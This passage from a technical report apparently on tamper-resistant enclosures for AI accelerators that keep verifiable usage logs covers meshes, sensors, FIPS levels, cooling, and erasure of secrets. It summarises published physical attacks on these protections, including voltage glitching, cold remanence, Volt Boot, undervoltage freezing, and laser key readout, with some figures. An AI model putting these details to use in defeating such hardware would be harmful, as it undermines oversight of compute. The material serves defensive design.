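The maker typically prints the mesh on a flexible film, wraps it around the circuit board and embeds the package in resin, a step called potting. The resin bonds to the mesh's lines, so peeling the film tears them. The resin also hides the layout from anyone planning a bypass and fills the spaces where a tool could move. A solvent strong enough to dissolve the resin is likely to damage the film too. Potting also holds the lines still, which reduces false alarms from vibration. Its main drawback for an accelerator is that resin conducts heat poorly.

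### Attacks that leave the mesh intact

Some attacks need no hole, so secure enclosures also contain sensors for conditions that an attacker might create from outside.

An attacker can chill SRAM to make it keep its contents for longer after the power goes off. A temperature sensor can trigger erasure while the memory is still warm enough to erase reliably. A sensor that measures how fast the temperature changes responds sooner, because freezing spray cools the enclosure much faster than the weather does.

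Voltage sensors guard against glitching, in which someone briefly disturbs the supply so that a processor makes a mistake. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker who replaces a device's firmware and times a glitch to coincide with the device's check of the firmware's signature. If the check wrongly passes, the device runs the attacker's code, which on an accelerator could undercount usage. A glitch can last well under a microsecond, so a sensor that samples the supply every 10 milliseconds would usually miss it. Detecting glitches requires a circuit that monitors the supply continuously, at least while the processor is running.

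The inside of a sealed enclosure is dark, so a light sensor can detect an open lid or a laser used to flip bits, though an attacker may work in darkness or at a wavelength the sensor does not register. Radiation sensors detect X-rays, which can reveal the layout of a mesh from outside and, in large doses, damage transistors. A customs scanner could also trigger a sensitive radiation sensor.

Petrie and Aarne suggest distributing several sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by attacking a single point.

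### IBM's coprocessors, from the 4758 to the 4769

IBM has sold cryptographic coprocessors with this kind of protection since 1997. These cards plug into a server and hold keys for banks and similar customers. The first, the 4758, received the world's first Level 4 validation under FIPS 140-1 in November 1998, according to the security policy for its successor model from IBM (2000). The successor had a "tamper-respondent membrane" around its electronics, as well as circuits that detected abnormal temperature and voltage. IBM also sold, under the same 4758 name, a version of the original with the same basic hardware but weaker tamper detection, which reached only Level 3.

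The 4764 followed in 2003, and then the 4765. IBM (2012) published the 4765's policy. The 4765 combines several processors in one chip, which gives an attacker a smaller target. It has temperature and voltage sensors both on the chip that holds the secrets and elsewhere in the enclosure, so that chilling only one part of the module would still trigger a response. It also reconditions the clock signal from the server, which makes it harder to cause errors by disturbing that signal.

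According to IBM (2023), the first version of the 4767 has one card inside a secure envelope, suspended above a second card. In the later version, the envelope encloses both cards.

For the 4769, IBM (2021) lists the conditions that trigger each response:

| What the device monitors | Holds the device in reset | Erases the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | | Any open or short |
| Temperature | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
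| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 or above 5.89 volts | Above 6.28 volts |
| 3.3-volt supply | | Above 4.2 volts |
| Battery | | Below 2.4 or above 4.2 volts |
| Settings of the tamper controller | | Any attempt to change them |
| Server's reset command | Always | |

IBM calls the milder response a soft tamper, after which the module restarts once conditions return to normal. The other response, a hard tamper, permanently disables the module.

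Low voltage on the 5-volt supply causes only a reset, because the voltage falls every time someone turns the server off. Low battery voltage destroys the secrets, so neglecting the battery has the same result as drilling into the module, although the module gives a warning first. An ordinary reset from the server counts as a soft tamper, so the number of soft tampers is a poor indicator of attacks.

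Pulling the card out of its slot triggers neither response. On the 4765, removal sets a warning that software can read, and the software may then erase the secrets. For a usage log, the chip could record the removal and report it at the next checkpoint, since a verifier would want to know that someone had moved an accelerator.

The 4769's list contains no light or radiation sensor. Its policy gives exact limits for voltage and temperature, but not the mesh layout or false-alarm rate. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers keep such details private because hardware security still relies partly on secrecy. That secrecy would complicate a treaty, since each side would want to inspect the protection on the other's chips.

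An accelerator maker could not simply copy IBM's limits. A busy AI chip runs close to the 83 °C limit, so the sensors would have to sit away from the hottest silicon or have higher limits. The resets could also interrupt training, because a job running on thousands of chips can be interrupted when one stops for a few seconds.

### What FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4 require

FIPS 140, the US government standard for HSMs, also covers software that handles cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each product, and the US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and issue certificates. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels, and Levels 1 and 2 require no response to intrusion.

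According to *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019), by the testing laboratory atsec, a Level 3 device must have a strong enclosure or coating and must detect and respond when someone opens a cover or door. It must also prevent anyone from probing the electronics through its openings. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that the response should immediately erase all unprotected secrets. For abnormal temperatures and voltages, the maker can either include sensors that respond to them or have a laboratory test that they do not compromise the device. atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024) adds that any tamper-evident seals must be individually identifiable, so that no one can replace a broken seal with an identical new one.

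Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure. The device must have the environmental sensors and resist deliberately induced faults such as voltage glitches.

The gap between these levels is large for a usage log. A Level 3 device may have a switch under its lid but no sensors in its walls, so an owner could drill through the side without setting off an alarm. Level 4 is the first level that addresses drilling by an owner who has plenty of time.

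A module can be FIPS validated without any physical protection. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists an active FIPS 140-3 certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, with an overall level of 1 and physical security marked "N/A."

Even a Level 4 certificate covers only part of what a customer runs. The certificate for IBM's 4769 covers the hardware and basic firmware, but not the operating system or applications. IBM warns that a module running this additional software is no longer operating as a validated module unless the software has its own validation. On a similar device, the certificate probably wouldn't cover the software that counts operations and writes the usage log.

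A certificate also doesn't show how much a successful attack would cost. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters a great deal for usage logs because an owner hiding a large training run would have to defeat thousands of enclosures, whereas a thief after a bank's keys may need to defeat only one.

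The certificates for IBM's recent devices were also issued under an older standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move to a historical list in September 2026, giving the date as the 21st in one place and the 22nd in another. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, gives the 21st. The certificates for IBM's 4769 and the newer 4770 (NIST's *Certificate #4558*) had that same expiry date. In April 2025, more than a year before the scheduled move, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating.

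The move did not weaken any mesh, and NIST still supports buying and using the older devices for existing systems. But a designer of a new system should look for a device with a FIPS 140-3 certificate and check its physical security level separately. The designer may also want to ask which model the laboratory physically tested. In September 2025, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* listed new guidance on reusing evidence from physical security tests.

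FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) has replaced that edition, so a contract that asks for compliance with "ISO/IEC 19790" should state which edition it means.

### Covers that need no battery

In 2018 Vincent Immler, who later coauthored the report by O'Gara and colleagues, published two designs with other researchers that were meant to protect a device with no power at all. One is an envelope, and the other is a cover made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. Both are enclosure PUFs, described earlier, and are built from a fine mesh of electrodes.

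When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for opens and shorts. It then derives a key from the capacitances between the electrodes, which drilling would change, and the device uses the key to decrypt its sensitive data. Immler and colleagues made 115 of the flexible covers, compared their measurements, and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3.

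This kind of cover could protect the device identity key while an accelerator is in storage. It can't replace the battery-backed counter by itself, because it produces the same key at every start, and that key would decrypt an old copy of the log's state just as easily as the newest one.

The cover could, however, make a separate counter chip much safer. The main objection to such a chip was that the owner can reach its wires. If the chip and its wires were under the cover, the owner would have to destroy the key to reach them, even with the power off. The accelerator could then keep its count through a power cut without a battery.

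Capacitances shift with temperature and age, so the device needs error correction to recover the same key each time. Correcting larger shifts also lets an attacker do more damage without destroying the key. This tradeoff would be harder to manage on an accelerator, since its cover could warm by tens of degrees within minutes. The device must also keep checking for tampering while it runs, because the key is then already in use.

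### A rotating mesh and a radio in the case

In 2022, Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann instead spun a coarse mesh, built from ordinary circuit boards, around the protected computer. An attacker has to work on the mesh while it moves or stop it, and an accelerometer that spins with the mesh detects any slowing. At a radius $r$ and angular speed $\omega$, it measures an acceleration of $\omega^2 r$. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 5 centimeters from the axis, this is about 56 times gravity, and slowing the mesh by 1% lowers the reading by slightly more than one gravity. Their working prototype used an accelerometer made for the car industry.

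A spinning mesh is attractive for an accelerator because it can have gaps that let cooling air through and still sweep the whole surface. But the motor has to keep running when main power is off. At an assumed 5 watts, it would empty a CR2032 in about eight minutes, if the cell could deliver that much power. Such a design would need a much larger battery or would have to erase its state in longer outages. Thousands of constantly spinning rotors would also need maintenance.

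The same year, Paul Staat and colleagues showed that radio waves can detect tampering inside a metal server case. A transmitter fills the case with a signal, which reflects off every surface, and a receiver records the resulting pattern. An object pushed into the case changes the pattern. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside. Detection was harder in a running server, partly because its fans move, but the system still reliably detected thicker needles over ten days.

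In 2025, Staat and other researchers added a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves. The panel gave the system many patterns to check, which made it harder for an attacker to fake the expected signal. It also reduced the effect of the fans and cut the necessary bandwidth from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz.

Radio sensing suits large enclosures because it needs no mesh on the walls. Its weakness is that a probe may get 16 millimeters inside before it is detected, so an enclosure that relied on radio sensing would need at least that much empty space between its wall and anything worth probing. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the original prototype was tested only with metal probes. Glass or plastic might disturb the radio waves less.

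### Getting a kilowatt out of the enclosure

A plug-in card like IBM's can draw at most 75 watts from a standard slot. Petrie and Aarne put a single Nvidia B200 accelerator at 1,200 watts, and all of that power has to leave the enclosure as heat.

The temperature difference across a layer is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P d}{k A}$$

where $P$ is the heat flow, $d$ the thickness of the layer, $k$ its thermal conductivity and $A$ its area. Pushing 1,200 watts through a millimeter of ordinary epoxy over 50 square centimeters would take a difference of 960 °C, so a fully potted accelerator is out of the question.

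One option in Petrie and Aarne's analysis is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The choice of material decides whether this works. For an assumed chip area of 16 square centimeters:

| Layer between chip and cooler | Thermal conductivity (watts per meter-kelvin) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic film, 0.05 millimeters | 0.2 | 190 °C |
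| Alumina ceramic, 0.1 millimeters | 25 | 3 °C |
| Silicon, 0.05 millimeters | 100 | 0.4 °C |

The usual mesh on plastic film is therefore unsuitable here. A mesh on ceramic or silicon could work, although each extra joint between layers would make the chip a few degrees hotter.

The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well and let air or liquid pass through the wall. Air needs large openings. Removing 1,200 watts of heat while the air warms by 15 °C takes about 66 liters of air a second. If the air moves at 5 meters a second, it needs an inlet of about 130 square centimeters and an outlet at least as large. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to check the foam's shape.

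Liquid cooling replaces two hand-sized openings with two narrow pipes, which are far easier to guard. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat at 1.7 liters a minute, which fits through a pipe 6 millimeters across at one meter a second. An attacker could still thread a thin tool along a pipe, so Petrie and Aarne also describe a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to an outside loop through a metal wall. This leaves no opening for liquid, but an attacker could drill through the wall from the outside, so it needs a sensor too. The sealed loop also needs a pump inside the enclosure, where nobody can repair it.

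All this assumes that the enclosure has to surround the accelerator. A mesh around only a small companion chip would pose almost no cooling problem, but it would leave the link from the accelerator exposed, as described earlier. The cooling problem is hard to avoid if the count must be protected from the point where the accelerator produces it.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a rack. The table assumes liquid cooling and uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as the example, which has four accelerators per tray and 72 in total.

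| Boundary | Cooling | Repair | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | All heat crosses the protective layer | Operator replaces one accelerator | Smallest; intruder needs tools such as an ion beam |
| Board | Cooler fits inside; two small pipes cross the wall | Operator replaces one board | Covers the wires to companion chips and power circuits |
| Tray | Two larger pipes cross the wall | One fault can take four accelerators out of service | One breach exposes four accelerators |
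| Rack | Building's water supply meets the enclosure at a heat exchanger | Almost certain to need repair every year | About nine square meters of wall; one breach exposes 72 accelerators |

The need for repairs is a major drawback of larger enclosures. If 5% of accelerators fail each year (an assumed rate), an enclosure with $n$ of them has a $1 - 0.95^n$ chance of at least one failure in a year. This is 5% for one accelerator, 19% for a tray and 98% for a rack. Every repair inside the boundary requires opening it, which gives the repairer an opportunity to tamper.

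Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure to replace failed ones. At a 5% annual failure rate, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about 16 accelerators in five years. They note that spares are easier to use in a rack like the NVL72, where all accelerators connect through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

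An important advantage of large enclosures is that designers can finish them sooner. A rack enclosure depends mostly on standard outer dimensions, while one around a chip needs the chip maker's help and years of work. But a single mesh layer over a rack's nine square meters, with lines every 0.2 millimeters, would contain about 45 kilometers of conductor, so radio sensing, seals and cameras are more practical at that size.

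The smallest boundary is the chip itself. Designers can lay a mesh in its top metal layers, as is common in smart cards. But makers mount AI chips upside down, so those layers face the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon faces the cooler. Laser probing works from the back, so a chip-level design also needs protection there.

For a usage log, a board-level enclosure with liquid cooling looks like the best compromise. It protects the wires that an owner could reach with simple tools, and a failure takes only one accelerator out of service. Petrie and Aarne recommend layering defenses. With a mesh on the chip inside a larger enclosure, an attacker would have to get ion-beam equipment past the outer wall before attacking the mesh. Where inspectors can visit, the outer layer could be one that shows damage, monitored by the cameras most data centers already have.

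### Missed intrusions and false alarms

Every sensor needs a threshold, and a more sensitive one misses fewer attacks but causes more false alarms. In the mesh with two halves, the bypass moved the midpoint voltage by 3 millivolts. A threshold of 5 millivolts would miss that change, while one of 0.1 millivolts would catch much smaller bypasses, but electrical noise alone might set it off.

Noise is the easier part to control. Suppose it is random, with a normal distribution, and the circuit takes 100 readings a second, or about 3.2 billion a year:

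| Threshold, in standard deviations of the noise | Readings in a row needed for an alarm | False alarms a year in 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18 million |
| 6 | 1 | 62,000 |
| 7 | 1 | 81 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.000006 |

Requiring three readings in a row is very effective and delays the alarm by only 20 milliseconds. A drill advancing at one millimeter a second would move 0.02 millimeters in that time. The method would not suit voltage glitches, which end before the second reading.

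The calculation assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last. Most false alarms probably come from disturbances that affect many readings in a row, and an accelerator produces several of these in normal use. When a training job starts or stops, the power drawn can change by hundreds of watts almost instantly, which disturbs the supply voltage and quickly changes the temperature. Both effects resemble the attacks that the sensors described above are meant to detect.

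Repeated heating can also break the mesh. Epoxy expands about three times as much as copper. Over 10 centimeters and a 50 °C rise, the difference is about 0.2 millimeters, and the materials pull against each other every time the load changes. Eventually a line may crack, which has the same effect on the circuit as a cut. Cold is a risk during shipping, since a device with the 4769's temperature limits would erase itself in a cargo area at −42 °C.

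Circuits commonly handle slow drift by updating the baseline for a normal reading. But if an attacker works slowly enough, the baseline shifts along with the damage and the circuit doesn't raise an alarm. Limiting the total drift allowed since the device left the factory prevents this, but it causes more false alarms in old devices.

Requiring two different sensors to agree would also reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to defeat only one of them. Letting any sensor trigger the response, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, is safer, but it produces more false alarms because each sensor adds its own.

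IBM's two sets of limits offer a better compromise. Mild heat or overvoltage only pauses the device, while a broken mesh erases everything. A usage-log design could also treat alarms differently after erasure. If the identity key survives in fuses, the verifier could readmit a chip remotely after a temperature alarm, which would let the designer set a tight temperature limit. A mesh alarm should lead to an inspection, because the chip's enclosure may have a hole in it. The cause of an alarm therefore has to reach the verifier in a form the owner can't alter. The 4765 leaves it in registers for the server to read, which is enough for a bank investigating its own equipment but not for a verifier that distrusts the server's owner.

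## Erasing the secrets, and how erasure can fail

When a tamper sensor is triggered, the device has to destroy its keys before the intruder's tools reach them. This deliberate erasure of keys and other secret values is called zeroization. In a battery-backed design, the protected state is only about 100 bytes, and the SRAM holding it loses data without power. But how quickly the data disappears depends on the temperature and on any charge left in the circuit, and an owner can influence both.

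### Ways to clear a memory

The simplest way to erase the secrets is to disconnect the memory's power supply. The charge in each cell then leaks away through transistors that are nominally off. This takes longer when the leakage current is smaller.

Connecting the supply line to ground erases the memory faster than disconnecting it. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tried both methods on eight memory chips made between 1987 and 2000. At 24 °C, the chips kept their data for 37 milliseconds to 13.1 seconds with the supply disconnected, and for 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds with it shorted to ground. Shorting leaves a few tenths of a volt in each cell, because the transistor joining the cell to the supply line stops conducting at that level. If power returns before the remaining charge leaks away, that charge restores the cell's old value.

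Skorobogatov (2018), in *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory*, found that briefly pulling the supply line below ground removes the remaining charge through diodes that form naturally between the transistors and the surrounding silicon. A five-microsecond pulse wiped the memory of every microcontroller tested, including one that normally kept its data for half a second without power. These were old designs with features of 250 nanometers or more, so a designer would have to check that the pulse works on a modern chip without damaging it.

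Overwriting does not depend on leakage. The log state and an identity key together take up 1,056 bits, or 33 words of 32 bits. Overwriting them takes a millisecond at one word per tick of a 32-kilohertz clock, the kind found in watches. Few chips have memory with an extra line that clears every cell at once, but Skorobogatov's 2018 paper mentions a Maxim microcontroller with two self-destruct inputs that wipe its memory within microseconds.

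| Method | Time | Energy needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the supply | Milliseconds to minutes | None | Cold and leftover charge prolong it |
| Short the supply to ground | Milliseconds to seconds | None | Cold prolongs it |
| Negative pulse | Microseconds | A little, stored in advance | Unproven on modern chips |
| Overwrite word by word | Up to a millisecond | Nanojoules | Needs a clock and working logic |
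| Clear all cells at once | Microseconds or less | Nanojoules | Needs special memory cells |

Energy is not a constraint. A one-microfarad capacitor charged to 3 volts holds 4.5 microjoules, enough to overwrite the state many times.

However, overwriting can leak information. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a circuit clears a key to zeros, the power it draws can reveal how many ones the key contained. For a 256-bit key, the total number of ones gives an attacker only about 5 bits of information, but a circuit that clears the key one byte at a time could reveal about 81 bits. Overwriting with random values avoids this leak.

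A cautious design would overwrite the memory, which works even if the owner is powering it from another source, and then short the memory's power supply in case the overwriting logic has stopped.

### Erasing without the processor or the clock

The main processor is a poor choice for erasing the secrets because it may be off while the chip is in a warehouse, or it may be running software that the owner has altered. The clock is also unreliable, since the owner may be able to stop it. The sensors should therefore trigger the erase circuit directly, and the battery should power both.

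An owner might remove the battery before tampering with the chip, but a capacitor can still power the erasure. A one-microfarad capacitor supplying 10 microamperes takes 60 milliseconds to fall from 3.0 to 2.4 volts, which is enough time for a one-millisecond overwrite. A designer can also connect the memory's supply to ground through a transistor that conducts unless the tamper circuit holds it off. This erases the memory whenever the tamper circuit loses power or fails, even if no one has tampered with the chip.

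If a device encrypts its store and keeps the key in SRAM, erasing that 32-byte key makes the whole store unreadable, along with any copies the owner has already taken. Overwriting a terabyte at a gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes, which is far too long during an intrusion.

Flash memory is hard to erase reliably. Skorobogatov disturbed the power supply of three flash-based microcontrollers before starting a full erase. In all three, the erase could reset the fuses that locked the main memory without erasing the memory itself, which left the data readable.

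The device should not encrypt usage log entries with a key that only the chip holds, because an intrusion would trigger erasure of that key and make evidence the verifier needs unreadable. The verifier can still check signed entries after the log key is erased. If the operator wants confidentiality, the chip can encrypt the entries with the verifier's public key.

### What the chip can do after erasure

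A device's response to tampering can vary in severity. In the mildest response, the device erases the log key, counter and latest hash but keeps its identity key, and the verifier can readmit it remotely.

A harsher response also erases the identity key and anything else the factory installed. The electronics still work, but nobody can verify that the device is genuine. It also loses its physical security certification, which applies to an intact enclosure with its original keys. IBM's coprocessors never return to service after such an alarm, while Ascom Hasler could put a meter through manufacturing again.

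The most severe response permanently disables the accelerator, for example by burning fuses that its main logic checks at every start. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary when a device must enforce limits on future use, because an overt adversary could otherwise break the enclosure and keep computing. For verifying past use, they think it is enough that tampering with many devices cannot go unnoticed.

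False alarms show how much the choice matters. The figures in the table are based on 100 false alarms a year among 10,000 chips, three weeks for a return to the factory, and a price of $30,000 per accelerator.

| Response | What the chip can do next | Annual cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the log state | Resynchronize remotely | 6 × 10^19 operations added to recorded totals |
| Erase the identity key as well | Nothing until someone restores its identity | 2,100 chip-days |
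| Disable the accelerator | Nothing | $3 million in hardware |

A usage log records the past, so the first two responses suit it better. Permanent disablement makes sense only if the same hardware also has to enforce a limit.

### What surviving data would be worth

Some erasure failures help the owner very little. The counter and latest hash are not secret, and preserving them through a power cut achieves little because the battery is meant to do that anyway. A rollback requires the owner to write old values back into the memory.

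The log key is different because anyone who reads it can sign forged entries. But the verifier stops accepting the key when it closes the epoch, and the forger also has to disable the halt at the checkpoint deadline. If the identity key is in the same memory, reading it is worse because it stays valid from one epoch to the next, though its thief also has to disable the halt.

The published attacks described below all read data or keep it alive. None of them put an old value back into protected memory.

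### Cold memory forgets slowly

SRAM can keep its data for a time after losing power, which is called remanence. Chilling the chip makes the data last longer because leakage falls steeply as the temperature drops. Designers in the 1980s found that remanence became serious at about −20 °C, and many devices treated anything colder as an attack. Skorobogatov found in 2002 that this rule no longer held. Several chips kept data for dangerously long periods above −20 °C, while others had to be at −50 °C or below to keep 80% of their data for a minute. Skorobogatov's poster *Hardware Security* gives a longest retention time of ten hours.

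An attacker can find a key without recovering every bit correctly. Skorobogatov calculated that someone who has 115 bits of a 128-bit key right, but doesn't know which 13 are wrong, has about 2^58 possibilities to try. Ten thousand computers that each test a billion keys a second would need six hours. With 25 wrong bits, the same computers would need about 800,000 years. A log key is probably an elliptic-curve signing key, which can be searched for more efficiently. An attacker could find a 256-bit key of this kind with 10% of its bits wrong in roughly 2^58 steps as well, although the search would need an enormous amount of storage.

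The 2002 measurements also suggest a conflict between long battery life and fast erasure. The chip that drew the least standby current, one nanoampere, kept its data longest, while the chip that drew the most, 1.7 microamperes, lost its data first. A designer who chooses low-leakage memory to extend battery life may therefore get memory that is slow to erase.

Newer chips generally lose their data faster when power is cut. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues found that, of three separate memory chips, the one made with the finest process, 90 nanometers, lost its data soonest. They also stored a picture in a microcontroller's memory. At room temperature, the picture began to degrade after 14 milliseconds without power and was gone after 45. At −25 °C, it was still almost perfect after 600 milliseconds.

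*SRAM Has No Chill*, which studies memory inside larger processors, reports an even more reassuring result. After a Raspberry Pi 4 was cooled to −40 °C and its power was interrupted for a few milliseconds, about half the bits in the processor's cache were wrong, as would be expected by chance. But battery-backed memory on an accelerator would probably use larger, less leaky transistors than a cache, so its designer cannot assume that it loses data as quickly.

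The defense is to erase the secrets actively and to test the erasure at low temperatures. IBM's 4769 erases itself below −38 °C, so its erasure has to work at that temperature. Skorobogatov's 2018 tests found larger differences within one batch of microcontrollers than between the averages of different models, so a good result from one sample is weak evidence about the others.

Remanence after a tamper response is less of a problem for the log key than for an identity key. The chip has lost its state and must resynchronize, which closes the epoch and makes a recovered log key useless. A recovered identity key would remain useful until the verifier revoked it.

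### Leftover charge and outside supplies

A processor shuts down at a much higher voltage than its memory needs to hold data. Williams, Jian and Hicks measured this gap in *Forget Failure* because they wanted to use it. Their microcontroller shuts down at about 1.8 volts, but its SRAM holds data down to about 0.4 volts. After a power failure, charge in the surrounding capacitors kept the voltage inside that range for almost an hour. Every bit survived five minutes at temperatures up to about 25 °C with a 10-microfarad capacitor, and up to about 55 °C with a 47-microfarad one.

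Williams and colleagues were building sensors that run on scavenged energy and lose power constantly, so for them this was a low-overhead way to save work. In a tamper response, it can leave secrets in memory after the battery is disconnected. If the tamper circuit disconnects the battery but leaves a 0.47-farad supercapacitor connected to the memory, the capacitor would take 28 days to fall from 3.0 to 0.4 volts at half a microampere. Even shorting it through a one-ohm switch would take about a second, compared with two microseconds for a one-microfarad capacitor. The disconnecting switch therefore has to sit between the memory and every large capacitor.

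An owner can also deliberately keep the memory powered. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that exploits the division of large chips into separately powered sections. The researchers held the voltage steady on a memory section's supply pin while the rest of the chip lost power and restarted. They recovered the contents of caches, registers and internal memory from three Arm-based processors with 100% accuracy, if the operating system had not disturbed the data first.

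Volt Boot requires that the attacker can reach the supply pin and that the chip runs software the attacker chose after the restart. The second requirement matters most for rollback, because software that can read a memory can often write to it too. A usage-log chip should therefore have no instruction that reads the keys or sets the counter. Only fixed logic should be able to change the counter, and only to increase it.

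Volt Boot is another reason for the tamper response to overwrite the memory instead of only cutting its power. Hardware should also clear any state marked as tampered at the next start, before software runs. *SRAM Has No Chill* explains that processors usually skip this step because clearing megabytes of memory would slow the start, but clearing the 33 words used here would not slow it noticeably.

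### Freezing the chip before it can erase

In an attack they call Chypnosis, Mitard and colleagues lowered the supply voltage to a level at which the logic stops but the memory still holds its data. At 0.64 volts instead of the usual 1.0, the clocks and alarm circuits in a 28-nanometer AMD FPGA stopped, while its registers kept their contents.

The chip's voltage monitor reported the drop when the voltage took 400 microseconds to fall, but not when it took 80. Two other sensors did detect that the clock had stopped, but the chip could not then overwrite the secrets with random values, because that step needed a clock edge that never arrived.

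With the chip frozen, Mitard and colleagues had time to take measurements. They used a laser to distinguish a stored one from a zero in a register. They also attacked a design protected against ordinary eavesdropping. After profiling it with about 20,000 measurements, they recovered the first byte of an encryption key from radio-frequency measurements on the supply line. They did not demonstrate recovery of a full 256-bit key, and they targeted ordinary registers, not battery-backed memory.

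Within months, Ruhr University Bochum (2025) announced that the team had bypassed the alert handler of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, running on an FPGA. The team had also tested a fix, which combines a clock monitor with a reset that acts without waiting for a clock. Microchip's *Chypnosis* (2025) confirmed that its PolarFire SoC was affected and recommended this fix. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* also recommended it, although AMD said it had not confirmed that the fix works. In December 2025, AMD was still investigating a dozen other product families, including Versal.

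In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested the fix on an FPGA running a trimmed version of OpenTitan, and it failed in the cold. At room temperature, the clock monitor detected the voltage drop and wiped the key. In a chamber at −36 °C, the monitor did not respond and the key survived. The monitor detects a stopped clock by sending the clock signal through a chain of delays. On this chip, the cold lengthened those delays, so the logic stopped working before the monitor could finish. The temperature alarm did not go off because its limit was −40 °C.

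Dana and colleagues restored the protection by surrounding the monitor with 1,500 small oscillators that act as heaters. The heaters warmed the chip from −29 to −22.5 °C and raised its core power from 30 to 323 milliwatts. A coin cell could not run them, because they would draw about 100 milliamperes at 3 volts, roughly 500 times what a CR2032 can supply continuously.

This problem is easier to solve in a data center than in the equipment Dana and colleagues had in mind, such as drones, which may have to work in arctic cold. A running accelerator should never be below freezing, so the chip can apply a strict temperature limit whenever main power is on and a looser one during shipping.

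The erase circuit also needs its own power supply. If it runs from the battery, lowering the accelerator's core voltage will not stop it. The owner could then try lowering the battery voltage instead, so the circuit must keep working at a lower voltage than the memory needs to hold data. A transistor that shorts the memory unless something holds it off meets this requirement well.

For a usage log, freezing is more worrying than remanence because the chip can resume operation with its state intact. The verifier then receives no report of a loss, and the stolen log key is still valid. But Mitard and colleagues took about 35 minutes to scan one register bit by laser. At that rate, 256 bits would take six days, during which the chip could not send a checkpoint. A verifier could require a new log key, authenticated with the identity key, after any gap in checkpoints longer than an hour or so.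 The chip would first report its final count, so missing entries would not be counted against an honest operator.

### Reading battery-backed memory with a laser

The battery creates a risk that SRAM without one avoids, because it preserves the keys while the chip is in a laboratory. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a 256-bit key from the battery-backed memory of a Xilinx FPGA made on a 20-nanometer process. The main power was off, so none of the chip's defenses were running.

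A laser shining through the back of the chip warms one transistor at a time, which slightly changes the current the memory draws by an amount that depends on the stored bit. Scanning the laser across the memory produces a map from which a person or a program can read the key. Battery-backed memory is a convenient target because it is usually the only circuit on the battery supply, so there is little electrical noise.

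Lohrke and colleagues developed the attack in less than seven hours and then needed only one measurement to obtain the key. Dana and colleagues put the rental price of such laboratory tools at a few hundred dollars an hour. At an assumed $400 an hour and one hour per chip, reading 10,000 chips would cost $4 million, which might not deter someone hiding a large training run. Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues later studied the method with cheaper equipment in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020).

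Lohrke and colleagues proposed a small protective circuit that works while the chip is off, and a prototype stopped them from extracting the key. The more general defense is an enclosure whose sensors run on the battery and cover the back of the chip. The FPGA had no such enclosure, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be to get past one. It does show that battery-backed memory without intrusion sensing can be less secure than memory that goes blank when it loses power.

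Reading the memory with a laser gives the owner the keys but does not change the counter. As with freezing, the memory keeps its state and the chip reports no loss.

### Values that leave an imprint

SRAM that holds the same value for years can retain a trace of it even after a complete erasure. In each cell, the transistors that stay on age faster than those that stay off, and become slightly harder to switch on. When the cell later starts up, it is more likely to take the opposite of the value it used to hold. Reading many start-up patterns can therefore reveal part of an old key.

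Heat speeds up this aging, and an accelerator's memory may stay warm for years. The attacker usually needs to run software on the device after the erasure, as Dana and colleagues note of earlier attacks of this type. Blocking software from the key memory therefore also defends against this attack, but an attacker might read the start-up pattern with a laser instead.

The standard remedy is to invert the stored key at regular intervals and use one extra bit to record whether it is currently inverted. Each transistor then spends half its time on, so both sides of the cell age equally. Inverting a few hundred bits once a minute takes almost no energy. The circuit must also clear the temporary register it uses for the swap, or the key will leave an imprint there.

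Only the keys need inversion, since the other values are not secret. Replacing the log key every month or so would also limit the imprint, which matters because an epoch in a battery-backed chip might otherwise last for years. An identity key kept in SRAM is harder to replace, so it needs inversion most.

### Tests to require

An assessor should require the following tests on samples from several production batches:

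1. **Erasure in the cold.** Trigger the tamper response at the lowest temperature the device tolerates, then measure how soon the memory matches its usual start-up pattern.
2. **Leftover charge.** Repeat the measurement with every capacitor fully charged and the battery removed.
3. **Outside power.** Confirm that the response still erases the keys when another source holds up the memory's supply.
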